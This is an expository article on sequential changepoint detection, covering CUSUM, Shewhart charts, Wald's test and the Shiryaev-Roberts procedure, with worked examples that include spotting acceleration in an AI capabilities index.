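# Sequential changepoint detection and the tradeoff between detection delay and false alarms

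## What it means to detect a change while the data are still arriving

Sequential changepoint detection is the branch of statistics that deals with data arriving one observation at a time from a process that may change at an unknown moment. After each observation, someone must decide whether to raise an alarm or wait for more data. Engineers and scientists use its methods in fields such as factory quality control, seismology, epidemic surveillance and computer security. In all of these fields, requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

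The same problem arises in measuring AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and reports that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Suppose an index like this produces a new record every three months, so that the trend predicts a gain of 3.5 points each time, and that the gains scatter around 3.5 with a standard deviation of 2 points, partly because the scores are uncertain. (Epoch's 90% interval for o3, an OpenAI model of April 2025, runs from 145.3 to 148.5.) If a new model then scores 6.5 points above the previous record, 3 points more than the trend predicts, someone has to decide whether to report that progress has accelerated or wait for the next model.

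If the rate really has risen, waiting means people will plan around the old rate for at least three more months. But an excess of 3 points is 1.5 standard deviations, and if the scatter follows a normal curve, an excess at least that large occurs in about one in fifteen models even when the rate hasn't changed. At four models a year, that would happen roughly once every four years.

Dating a break in a completed series, which statisticians call the offline problem, is different from the online problem of deciding whether a new model's score signals a change, and mostly easier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, analyzes ECI scores running to at least November 2025 and dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. The analysts therefore had about nineteen months of scores from after the break to compare with the earlier ones. *Detecting Changes in Real-Time Data*, by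 Johnson, Moriarty and Peskir, explains that only accuracy matters offline, because the dataset is fixed, while the average delay also matters online. The online analyst also has less data. In the week when an early warning would be most useful, only one observation comes from after the change, if there was a change.

### Why a repeated 5% test goes wrong

The obvious online method is to rerun an ordinary significance test whenever a new score comes in. When nothing has changed, a 5% test has a one in twenty chance of a false positive, but only if it is run once.

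Medical statisticians met the problem in clinical trials, where investigators like to look at the results while patients are still enrolling. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed cancer trials and found that many analysed their results every four to six months. He tabulated the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two equally good treatments when investigators test the accumulating data at the 5% level each time. The chance is 8% after two tests, 14% after five, 19% after ten, 25% after twenty, 37% after a hundred and 53% after a thousand. With unlimited testing it is 100%.

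These figures rise more slowly than they would if the tests were independent, because each test reuses all the data from the one before. A series that looked unremarkable at the ninth test will probably look unremarkable at the tenth. Ten independent tests would give a false positive 40% of the time, compared with Pocock's 19%.

But this protection weakens as data accumulate. For a running average of independent observations, the correlation between the test statistic after n observations and the one after a larger number m is √(n/m). Between the 10th observation and the 1,000th it is only 0.1, because most of the data in the later average are new. The same holds between the 1,000th and the 100,000th. Someone who keeps testing at the 5% level therefore keeps getting nearly independent 5% chances of a false alarm, and eventually one occurs. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) pointed out in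 *Monitoring Structural Change* that this happens with economic series. A "one-shot" test, built to find a break in a fixed historical dataset, will signal a nonexistent break with probability one if the analyst reapplies it each time new data arrive.

Experimenters can stop a trial on a false positive without acting in bad faith. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, studied companies that compare two versions of a web page by showing each to some of their visitors. They reproduce a dashboard from a trial in which the two versions were identical. The displayed "chance to beat baseline" still rose past 95% at one point, and a user watching the screen could have stopped there and declared a winner. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh argue that users watch because they reasonably want to find true effects quickly. The error arises because the statistic is not valid when users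 monitor the results and can stop at any time.

Pocock's remedy was a stricter level for each test. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each test must reach 0.0158 with five planned looks, or 0.0106 with ten. In a lymphoma trial that he used as an illustration, the fifth and last comparison came out below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so he called the apparent advantage of one drug combination "interesting but inconclusive". The correction requires investigators to fix the number of looks in advance. They can do that in a trial, which has a last patient, but people who follow AI progress or a factory's output don't know how many observations there will be. They need a measure of risk that doesn't depend on a planned end.

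### The basic quantities

We write the observations as X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. In the example, we calculate each one by subtracting the 3.5 points the trend predicts from a new record's gain over the last record, then dividing by the standard deviation of 2 points. The 6.5-point gain becomes x = 1.5. The observations average zero if the rate of progress is unchanged and more than zero if it has risen.

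The **change point**, ν, is the unknown moment at which the distribution of the observations changes. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, define it as the number of the last observation from the old distribution, so if ν = 8, the ninth observation is the first from the new one. Other authors use the number of the first observation from the new distribution, which makes ν larger by one. If no change happens, ν is infinite.

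A **stopping rule** determines whether to raise an alarm now or wait, using only the data seen so far. "Report an acceleration once three records in a row have beaten the trend" is a stopping rule, and its alarm can come at the third record. "Report an acceleration at the first of three records in a row that beat the trend" isn't one, because following it would require knowing the next two records in advance. Retrospective accounts of AI progress often date a change in the second way, which makes it look as if an alarm could have come earlier than any stopping rule allows.

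An alarm at observation τ is a **false alarm** if τ is at or before ν. If τ is after ν, the **detection delay** is τ − ν observations, and the spacing of the observations determines the delay in calendar time.

It is less obvious how to measure the risk of false alarms, because the probability of one before the change depends on when the change happens, which is unknown. Johnson and his co-authors explain that the usual solution is to suppose the change never happens and calculate how long the rule would run, on average, before raising an alarm. This is the **average run length** to false alarm, γ. For example, suppose a rule looks only at the newest observation and has a 5% chance of raising an alarm each time when nothing has changed. Its average run length is 1/0.05 = 20 observations, or five years at four observations a year. This is only an average, and the chance of at least one false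 alarm within those five years is 64%.

*Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) notes that procedures calibrated to a finite average run length still eventually raise a false alarm with probability one. But this calibration gives the user a stated frequency of false alarms, which can be weighed against the consequences of each one. The "5%" on a repeated significance test gives no such frequency.

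### How much one observation is worth

The standard way for a rule to score the evidence in each observation is the **likelihood ratio**, which is the observation's probability under the post-change distribution divided by its probability under the pre-change one. A ratio of 3 means the observation is three times as probable if the change has happened as if it has not. For independent observations the ratios multiply, so it is convenient to take their logarithms and add them.

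Suppose the observations follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the change raises their mean from 0 to δ. (Assume for now that the monitor knows δ.) The two densities are

f₀(x) = (1/√2π) exp(−x²/2) and f₁(x) = (1/√2π) exp(−(x − δ)²/2).

The constants cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm leaves the difference of the exponents:

log [f₁(x)/f₀(x)] = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δx − δ²/2 = δ(x − δ/2).

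So an observation counts as evidence for the change if it lies above δ/2, halfway between the old mean and the new, and as evidence against the change if it lies below. Before the change, when x averages 0, the log likelihood ratio averages −δ²/2. After the change, when x averages δ, it averages δ(δ − δ/2) = δ²/2. This second average is the **information per observation**, I, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old:

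I = δ²/2.

If the variance is σ² instead of 1, the same steps give δ²/(2σ²). Halving the size of the change therefore cuts the information per observation to a quarter, while halving σ quadruples it.

For the new model, let δ = 1, which means an extra 2 points per quarter, or an acceleration from 14 to 22 points a year. Then I = 0.5, and the observed x = 1.5 has a log likelihood ratio of 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1.0. The score is about 2.7 times as probable if progress has accelerated by that much as it is if nothing has changed. Someone who gave the acceleration a 10% probability beforehand should now give it about 23%. That is useful evidence, but weak support for announcing a change. Even if the acceleration is real, the next observation has a 31% chance of falling below the midpoint between the old and new means, which would favor no change.

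(The sums treat successive gains as independent. Real ones are not quite, because an error that inflates one record also shrinks the gain to the next.)

### Two thresholds on one series

Adding up the log likelihood ratios from the first observation works badly, because a long stretch before the change builds up a large negative total that evidence of the change must first cancel. The CUSUM test fixes this by resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

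Here are thirteen invented observations with δ = 1. The change comes after the eighth.

| Observation | x | Log likelihood ratio (x − 0.5) | Running sum, reset at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 7 | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 9 (first after the change) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
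| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 11 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 13 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

With a threshold of 1, observation 3, which has the same value as the new model's score in the example, sets off a false alarm. With a threshold of 2, the real change sets off the first alarm at observation 13, after a delay of five observations. If the user of the lower threshold had started again from zero after the false alarm, the second alarm would have come at observation 10, after a delay of two. With one observation a quarter, the lower threshold detects the change nine months sooner, but its user would have wrongly announced an acceleration at observation 3.

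(Without the resets, the total would have stood at −4.0 when the change came and would still have been negative at observation 13.)

Over many series, the average run length before a false alarm is about 11 observations for the threshold of 1 and about 39 for the threshold of 2, by a standard approximation. The average detection delays are about 2.6 and 4.4 observations if the sum is zero when the change occurs. In quarterly data, the higher threshold adds between five and six months of delay and lengthens the average time to a false alarm from under three years to nearly ten. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms and late alarms do, which can't be determined from the statistics.

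Smaller changes make the tradeoff between delay and false alarms harsher. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) run the same test on a simulated series whose mean rises by only 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations, a shift too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change, but lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at observation 112. Even the delay of 60 looks lucky, because the information per observation is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, and a sum that climbed steadily at that rate would need 400 observations to get from zero to 2. Xie and colleagues point out that a delay of 60 samples is one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second and two months for a daily series. For an index with four new records a year, it would be fifteen years.

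## Control charts and Page's cumulative sum test, 1924–1954

E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published the CUSUM test in the journal *Biometrika* in 1954. Factories had been using control charts for about thirty years by then. An inspector with a control chart raises an alarm when a single measurement lies far from the usual average, which works well for large changes but badly for small ones. Page's test does better on small changes because it adds up the evidence from successive measurements. He built it from a test that Abraham Wald had published in 1945.

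### Shewhart's three-sigma limit

Around 1920 Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, had a problem with over-correction. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the company had learned that repeatedly adjusting a process to offset departures from the average could make its output more variable. If an item comes out slightly large by chance, correcting the machine makes the next items too small. But a large deviation, or several in a row on the same side of the average, might mean something has gone wrong. Western Electric asked Walter Shewhart, a physicist on its staff, how to tell the two situations apart.

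*How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, from the US standards institute NIST, dates Shewhart's first sketch of a control chart to a memorandum of 16 May 1924. In the memorandum, reproduced in Hunter's *The First Control Chart*, Shewhart told his supervisor that the chart would indicate whether variations in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. To make the chart, an inspector plots each measurement in time order on a graph with a horizontal line at the long-run average and a limit on either side. The usual practice had been to lump measurements together, which can hide a shift halfway through a batch.

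Shewhart put the limits three standard deviations (3σ) from the average. If the measurements follow a normal curve with a known mean and standard deviation, each one has a 0.00135 probability of exceeding the upper limit when nothing has changed. The average run length with only an upper limit is therefore 1/0.00135, or about 740 observations. Adding a lower limit doubles the probability of a false alarm at each observation and reduces the average run length to about 370.

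According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Shewhart found in many industrial processes that 3σ limits roughly balanced the cost of searching for nonexistent faults against the cost of missing real ones. He didn't choose the number three to get a particular run length. British engineers preferred to define the limits by probability, and in 1935 their standards body adopted limits that a stable process would cross one time in a thousand on each side. Shewhart kept to 3σ partly because he could calculate it without assuming a shape for the distribution, but the run length still depends on that shape. Failure counts, for example, have a long upper tail, so they cross an upper 3σ limit more often than normally distributed data would.

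The chart is slow to detect small changes. If the mean rises by δ standard deviations, a reading crosses the upper limit when its random part exceeds 3 − δ. For a rise of one standard deviation, the probability is 0.023, so the average delay is 44 observations, or eleven years for an index with four new records a year. Every reading in that time could be 1.5 without setting off an alarm, because the inspector judges each one alone. Xie and colleagues call this "information loss".

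As a partial remedy, Shewhart told inspectors from 1941 to look also for long runs, such as seven or more consecutive points on the same side of the average. When nothing has changed, seven in a row above the average occur about once every 254 observations. After a rise of one standard deviation, they take about 15 observations to appear. Used alone, the rule would detect this change three times as fast as the upper limit does, with about three times as many false alarms. But it still wastes information, since a reading of 0.1 counts as much as a reading of 2.5 and a single reading just below the average ends the run.

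### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the size of every reading to choose between two hypotheses about an entire series, such as a mean of 0 and a mean of δ. After each observation, the experimenter multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far. The experimenter stops and chooses δ if the product reaches an upper boundary A, stops and chooses 0 if it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise takes another observation.

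Let α be the acceptable probability of choosing the new mean when the old one is true, and β the acceptable probability of the opposite mistake. Wald's boundaries are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives the upper boundary as follows. Every series that ends there is at least A times as probable under the new mean as under the old, because that is the condition for stopping. The probabilities of all such series add up to 1 − β under the new mean and α under the old, so 1 − β is at least Aα, and A can be at most (1 − β)/α. (Wald's boundaries are approximate because the product usually jumps a little past the boundary.) This argument holds however many times the experimenter looks at the data, so the test doesn't need the planned number of looks that Pocock's correction for clinical trials required.

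With α = 0.01 and β = 0.10, the boundaries are 90 and about 0.10. For normally distributed readings, the experimenter can add up how far each lies above the midpoint between the two means and stop when the total is high or low enough.

Wald's test can't yet be used to monitor a process, as a series of 35 hourly readings in Maghsoodloo's notes illustrates. The target mean is 12, the alternative is 13 and the variance is 1.8. With the error rates above, the running total of (reading − 12.5) has boundaries at 8.1 and −4.1. The total reaches −4.6 at the eighth reading, so the test ends in favour of a mean of 12. The last five readings average 14.4, but they come more than twenty hours after the test has ended.

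Ignoring the lower boundary doesn't help, because without resets the total falls to −23.1 by the thirtieth reading and recovers only to −13.6. Maghsoodloo's chart works this way, so it shows a process in control at the end of the series.

### Page's recursion

Page's solution was to begin a new test whenever the old one ended in favour of no change. He also moved the lower boundary up to zero, so that a new test begins as soon as the evidence for a change has disappeared. For readings in standard deviations from the baseline, his rule is

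Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k), starting from S₀ = 0,

with an alarm when Sₙ exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is the **reference value**, the amount by which a reading has to beat the baseline before it counts as evidence of a change. If Maghsoodloo's readings go through the same sum with resets, the total is zero at the thirtieth reading and 9.5 at the thirty-fifth, past the boundary of 8.1.

For a change of δ standard deviations, the best choice of k is δ/2. The log likelihood ratio of a reading x is δ(x − δ/2), so Page's sum with k = δ/2 is the running sum of log likelihood ratios divided by δ. A threshold of h on Page's sum is therefore equivalent to a threshold of δh on the running sum of log likelihood ratios.

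The reference value also limits false alarms. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that a plain sum of deviations from the baseline wanders further from zero as data accumulate, even if nothing has changed. After 100 readings its standard deviation is 10. Subtracting the reference value k from each reading makes the sum drift steadily downward until the mean rises. With a threshold of 4, Page's rule has an average run length of 27 observations if k = 0 and about 335 if k = 0.5.

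Here is the calculation for nine standardised readings, with k = 0.5 and h = 4. The last column contains the same sum without resets.

| Reading | x | x − 0.5 | Page's sum S | Sum without resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
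| 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

The sum passes 4 at the ninth reading and raises an alarm. A three-sigma chart would not have raised one, since the highest reading is 2.0.

The last five readings average 1.34. An average of five readings has a standard deviation of 0.45 when nothing has changed, so 1.34 is 3.0 standard deviations above the baseline, about as unusual as a single reading at Shewhart's limit. This comparison slightly overstates the evidence, because we picked those five after seeing the data, and a long series contains many groups of five. The average run length of Page's test accounts for this because it includes alarms from groups of any length, wherever they begin. The call was also close, since a threshold of 5 would not yet have produced an alarm.

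### A search over past change points

Restarting the sum at zero gives the same result as checking every possible date for the change.

Suppose the inspector knew that any change must have come just before the third reading. The evidence for it would be the sum of the log likelihood ratios from the third reading onward. An inspector who doesn't know the date can calculate this sum for every possible starting point and keep the largest. That amounts to using the maximum-likelihood estimate of the change point, the date that makes the observed data most probable. At the ninth reading in the example, the sums are:

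| First reading after the supposed change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood ratio | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The largest is 4.2, exactly the value of Page's sum.

Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show why the two always agree. Write zₙ for the log likelihood ratio of the nth reading and Tₙ for the largest of the sums after n readings. When a new reading arrives, it adds the same zₙ₊₁ to every sum. The old candidates therefore stay in the same order, and whichever was ahead remains ahead. One possibility is new, namely that no change has happened yet, and the evidence for that is an empty sum, or zero. So

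Tₙ₊₁ = max(Tₙ + zₙ₊₁, 0),

which is Page's recursion. The inspector can throw away all the earlier readings and remember a single number. (The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure keeps the evidence for every starting date instead of only the best one, and handles the same nine readings somewhat differently.)

The last column of the earlier table gives a third way to see it. Without resets, the sum reaches its lowest point, −2.2, at the fourth reading and is 2.0 at the ninth, so the difference is again 4.2. The unreset sum tends to fall before a change and rise afterwards, so the reading where it is lowest is a natural guess at the change point. This is also the last reading at which Page's sum was zero. In the example, the estimate is ν = 4.

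This estimate of when the mean rose is much less certain than the conclusion that it rose. A log likelihood ratio of 4.2 means that the nine readings are 67 times as probable if the mean rose by one standard deviation after the fourth reading as if it never rose. But they are still 33 times as probable if the rise came one or two readings earlier, so the best date is only twice as well supported as either of those.

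### Run lengths and Siegmund's approximation

Page also introduced the average run length and used it to measure both false alarms and detection delay. When a factory starts making bad products, the delay determines how much scrap it produces before anyone acts.

Page's rule is a chain of Wald tests, so in principle we can calculate its average run length and average delay from those tests. If each test has probability p of ending at h rather than at zero, the inspector goes through 1/p tests on average before an alarm, so the average run length is the average length of one test divided by p. With k = 0.5 and no change, 69% of the tests end at their first reading, because that reading falls below 0.5. But p and the average length of a test are hard to find when the readings are normal, because neither has a simple exact formula.

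David Siegmund published a good approximation in his 1985 book *Sequential Analysis*. Let μ be the true mean of the readings in standard deviations from the baseline, so that μ = 0 before the change and μ = δ after it. Define Δ = μ − k, the average amount by which the sum grows at each reading if we leave out the resets, and b = h + 1.166. Then

average run length ≈ [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²),

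or b² when Δ is exactly zero. The added 1.166 corrects for the fact that the sum moves in jumps. It usually lands somewhat beyond h or below zero, as if the boundaries were further apart than they are.

A test aimed at a change of one standard deviation uses k = 0.5. The formula becomes 2(eᵇ − b − 1) before the change, where Δ = −0.5, and 2(e⁻ᵇ + b − 1) after it, where Δ = 0.5. With h = 4, b is 5.166 and eᵇ is about 175.2, so the average run length before a false alarm is 2(175.2 − 6.166), or about 338 observations. The average delay is 2(0.006 + 4.166), or 8.34 observations.

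The statistical software company SAS publishes more exact values for a one-sided test, which start the sum at zero:

| Threshold h | Quantity | Siegmund's formula | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Average run length to false alarm | 338.1 | 335.4 |
| 4 | Average delay, one-sigma change | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| 5 | Average run length to false alarm | 938.2 | 930.9 |
| 5 | Average delay, one-sigma change | 10.34 | 10.38 |

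The formula is within 1% in every case. As an independent check, Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts*, the manual page for a statistics program, quotes a run length of 168 from a 1982 paper by Lucas and Crosier for a two-sided test with h = 4, which watches for changes in both directions. A two-sided test is two one-sided tests running together, so it has twice as many false alarms as a one-sided test, whose run length is therefore 336.

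The approximation gets worse for large changes. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, simulated 10,000 series for each of a range of changes and concluded that the formula was never off by more than 2%. Their tables support this only for changes up to about one and a half standard deviations, which includes the small changes Page designed his test to detect. For a change of 3.5 standard deviations, the formula gives a delay of 1.50 observations, while their simulations give 1.73.

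By Siegmund's formula, raising h from 4 to 5 multiplies the run length by about 2.8 and adds two observations to the delay. Raising it again to 6 has nearly the same effect, with SAS giving a run length of 2,553 and a delay of 12.37. In general, the run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only linearly. This favors a higher threshold in a factory that measures something every minute. With four observations a year, however, two more observations take six months, and a run length of 335 observations is already 84 years.

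### How CUSUM compares with a control chart

The table below compares a three-sigma upper limit with a CUSUM test that uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. The figures for the limit are calculated from the normal distribution, and the CUSUM figures are published by SAS.

| Rise in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (run length to false alarm) | 741 | 931 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 38.0 |
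| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects a rise of one standard deviation about four times as fast as Shewhart's three-sigma limit, with fewer false alarms. This agrees with a 1976 comparison by Lucas that JMP's *Interpret a Two Sided CUSUM Chart* cites. For changes of three standard deviations or more, Shewhart's limit is faster. Bourazas explains this by treating Shewhart's limit as a special case of Page's test, with k = 3 and h = 0. Since the best k is half the size of the change, a three-sigma limit suits a change of six standard deviations. He notes that inspectors often use both charts together.

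A single example can exaggerate how quickly CUSUM detects a change. Bourazas simulates twenty samples of five measurements each, with the measurements rising by 0.2 standard deviations after the tenth sample. None of the sample averages crosses its three-sigma limits, while a CUSUM test with k = 0.25 and an average run length of 200 gives an alarm at the third sample after the change. But the ten sample averages after the change happened to lie about three times as far above the baseline as expected. By Siegmund's formula, the average delay for this test is about 22 samples. The three-sigma chart would need almost 180, but part of CUSUM's advantage comes from accepting more false alarms, since the chart's average run length is 370 rather than 200.

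Page's test also needs a value for δ, but nobody monitoring a process knows how large the next change will be. A moderate error in δ adds little delay. For example, among tests with an average run length of 200, the one designed for a rise in the mean of half a standard deviation detects that rise in about 19 observations on average. A test designed for a rise of one standard deviation takes about 22 observations to detect the same half-deviation rise, and one designed for two takes about 34. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the test is optimal, in a precise sense, when δ matches the actual change.

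In 1959 S. W. Roberts proposed another way to combine past readings with new ones, the exponentially weighted moving average. Each new average is a fraction λ of the latest reading plus 1 − λ of the previous average, so older readings gradually lose influence. The method raises an alarm when the average moves too far from the baseline. It detects small changes about as well as CUSUM.

All the run lengths above assume that the readings are independent and that their standard deviation is constant. Violating either assumption can change the run lengths. Bourazas calculates that if the standard deviation doubles while the mean stays the same, a CUSUM test with an average run length of 200 will give an alarm after about 15 observations. The process has changed, but an analyst who read the alarm as a rise in the mean would be mistaken.

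Correlation between successive readings can do as much damage. The same test's average run length falls from 200 to 38 with a correlation of 0.5 and rises to 743 with a correlation of −0.5. Negative correlation is more likely for gains between successive records on an AI index, since an inflated record shrinks the next gain, so correlation should make false alarms rarer there than the tables imply. The usual remedy is to fit a model of the correlation to data from before the change and apply CUSUM to the model's prediction errors. This requires enough earlier data to estimate the correlation.

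## The Bayesian formulation and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, 1952–1966

Shewhart and Page wanted rules that worked well and were easy for inspectors to apply. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that neither man was trying to prove his rule was the best possible. Such a proof needs a definition of "best", and in a factory the obvious one is money. Girshick and Rubin (1952) used that definition in *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model*, two years before Page's paper.

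Their model is a machine with four possible states. It produces well in one, produces badly in another, and is under repair in the other two. The owner knows the probability of each move between states and how income depends on the state, but has to judge from the finished items whether the machine is still working well. All the useful information in those items is contained in the **posterior probability** that the machine is in the bad state, meaning the probability given all the observations so far. The best policy is to repair the machine when this probability passes a critical value.

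Albert Shiryaev, a mathematician at the Steklov Institute in Moscow, studied a simpler problem with one change and no repairs. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1961 dissertation on it, supervised by Andrei Kolmogorov. *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (Shiryaev, 1963) showed that the rule with the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm also depends only on the posterior probability.

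### Shiryaev's problem

Shiryaev treated the change point as random. Before each observation, if the change hasn't happened yet, it happens with probability ρ. The probability that observation k is the last from the old distribution is then

P(ν = k) = ρ(1 − ρ)ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The changepoint ν has a geometric prior with parameter ρ. If ρ = 0.01, the change comes after 99 observations on average. The monitor knows ρ and the distributions before and after the change, but not ν.

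Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, write the costs in a convenient form. A false alarm costs 1 and each observation of delay costs c, so the best rule minimises

P(false alarm) + c × (expected delay).

If a false alarm does as much harm as 50 observations of delay, c is 0.02.

Let pₙ be the posterior probability, after n observations, that the change has happened. Updating it takes two steps. The change may happen just before the next observation, which raises the probability to

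q = pₙ + (1 − pₙ)ρ.

Then the observation arrives, with likelihood ratio L, and Bayes' rule gives

pₙ₊₁ = qL / (qL + 1 − q).

In the CUSUM example, where the change to detect is a rise of one standard deviation, ρ = 0.01 gives a posterior probability of 31.8% after eight readings. The possibility of a change just before the ninth reading raises this to 32.5%. The ninth reading is 2.0, which has a likelihood ratio of exp(1.5), or 4.48, so it raises the posterior probability to 0.325 × 4.48 / (0.325 × 4.48 + 0.675), or 68%.

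### Why the best rule is a threshold

The best rule is for the monitor to raise the alarm once the posterior probability p reaches a fixed threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee prove this by comparing the loss from stopping with the loss from waiting. Their proof excludes a threshold that moves over time and a rule with several separate ranges of p in which to stop.

If loss is measured in observations of delay, a false alarm has a loss of λ = 1/c. If the monitor stops now, the alarm is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is λ(1 − p). This falls linearly from λ to zero as p rises from 0 to 1.

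Waiting for another observation adds p to the expected loss, because with probability p the change has already happened and detection is delayed by one more observation. The total also includes the expected loss from acting as well as possible afterwards. For any fixed plan, the expected loss is a straight line in p, since it averages the plan's loss if the change has happened and its loss if it hasn't, weighted by p and 1 − p. At each p, the best plan is the one with the lowest line, and the minimum of many straight lines is a concave curve, one that never bends upward.

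Let p be the probability, given the observations so far, that the change has already happened. The expected loss from stopping is a straight line in p, and the expected loss from waiting is a concave curve. At p = 0 an alarm would certainly be false, so waiting has the lower expected loss. At p = 1 stopping does. The line therefore starts above the curve and ends below it, crossing it exactly once, and the crossing is the threshold. The threshold stays the same over time because, under a geometric prior, a change that has not yet happened always has the same chance of happening at the next step.

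The threshold also limits false alarms. If the monitor stops only when p is at least 90%, at most 10% of alarms are false. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, with ρ = 0.01 and a change of one standard deviation, a threshold of 90% gave false alarms in 5.9% of series and an average delay of 8.9 observations. Raising the threshold to 99% reduced false alarms to 0.56% of series but increased the average delay to 13.9 observations. Both false-alarm rates are well below the guaranteed limits of 10% and 1% because p usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it.

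All of this depends on ρ. With ρ = 0.001 instead of 0.01, the posterior probability after the ninth reading is 17% instead of 68%. A factory may have years of breakdown records from which to estimate ρ, but most things people monitor have no such records.

A geometric prior also implies that the change is certain to come eventually, so p climbs towards 1 even if the observations carry almost no information. With ρ = 0.01, it passes 90% after 230 observations, and the monitor raises an alarm because of the prior alone. This is the right decision if ρ is known to be 0.01, but if ρ was a guess, the alarm announces a change that nothing in the data supports.

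### Letting the chance of a change go to zero

One way to avoid choosing ρ is to see what happens to Shiryaev's rule as ρ becomes very small. The calculation is easier with posterior odds, p/(1 − p), than with probabilities. Since 1 − q = (1 − pₙ)(1 − ρ), the two-step update becomes

new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × L.

As ρ shrinks, the odds shrink to zero with it, because a very rare change remains improbable whatever the data. But the odds divided by ρ do not shrink. If we call this ratio R and divide both sides by ρ, we get

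Rₙ₊₁ = (1 + Rₙ) / (1 − ρ) × Lₙ₊₁.

Now ρ appears only in the factor 1 − ρ, which goes to 1. In the limit,

Rₙ₊₁ = (1 + Rₙ) × Lₙ₊₁, starting from R₀ = 0.

The **Shiryaev–Roberts procedure** raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold A. According to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011), Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts arrived at it independently. Shiryaev considered a change in the drift of Brownian motion, a continuous-time random process. In a 1966 paper on control charts, Roberts, who had proposed the exponentially weighted moving average in 1959, considered a shift in the mean of normal observations. Moshe Pollak named the procedure in 1985.

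Expanding the recursion gives R = L₂ + L₁L₂ after two observations and R = L₃ + L₂L₃ + L₁L₂L₃ after three. Each term is the likelihood ratio for one possible starting date of the change, so R adds up the evidence for all possible dates, while CUSUM uses only the largest term.

To compare the two on the nine readings, we need thresholds that give the same average run length. CUSUM with a threshold of 4 has a run length of about 336 observations. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) reports that for a change of one standard deviation, A = 280 gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure a run length of 501. The ratio of threshold to run length is almost constant at 0.56, so a run length of 336 requires an A of about 188.

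| Reading | x | Likelihood ratio | R | Posterior probability if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.8% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.5% |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.46 | 5.51 | 5.3% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.49 | 9.71 | 9.1% |
| 7 | 1.7 | 3.32 | 35.6 | 26.9% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 44.6 | 31.8% |
| 9 | 2.0 | 4.48 | 204.6 | 68.3% |

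R passes 188 at the ninth reading, the same one at which CUSUM raises its alarm.

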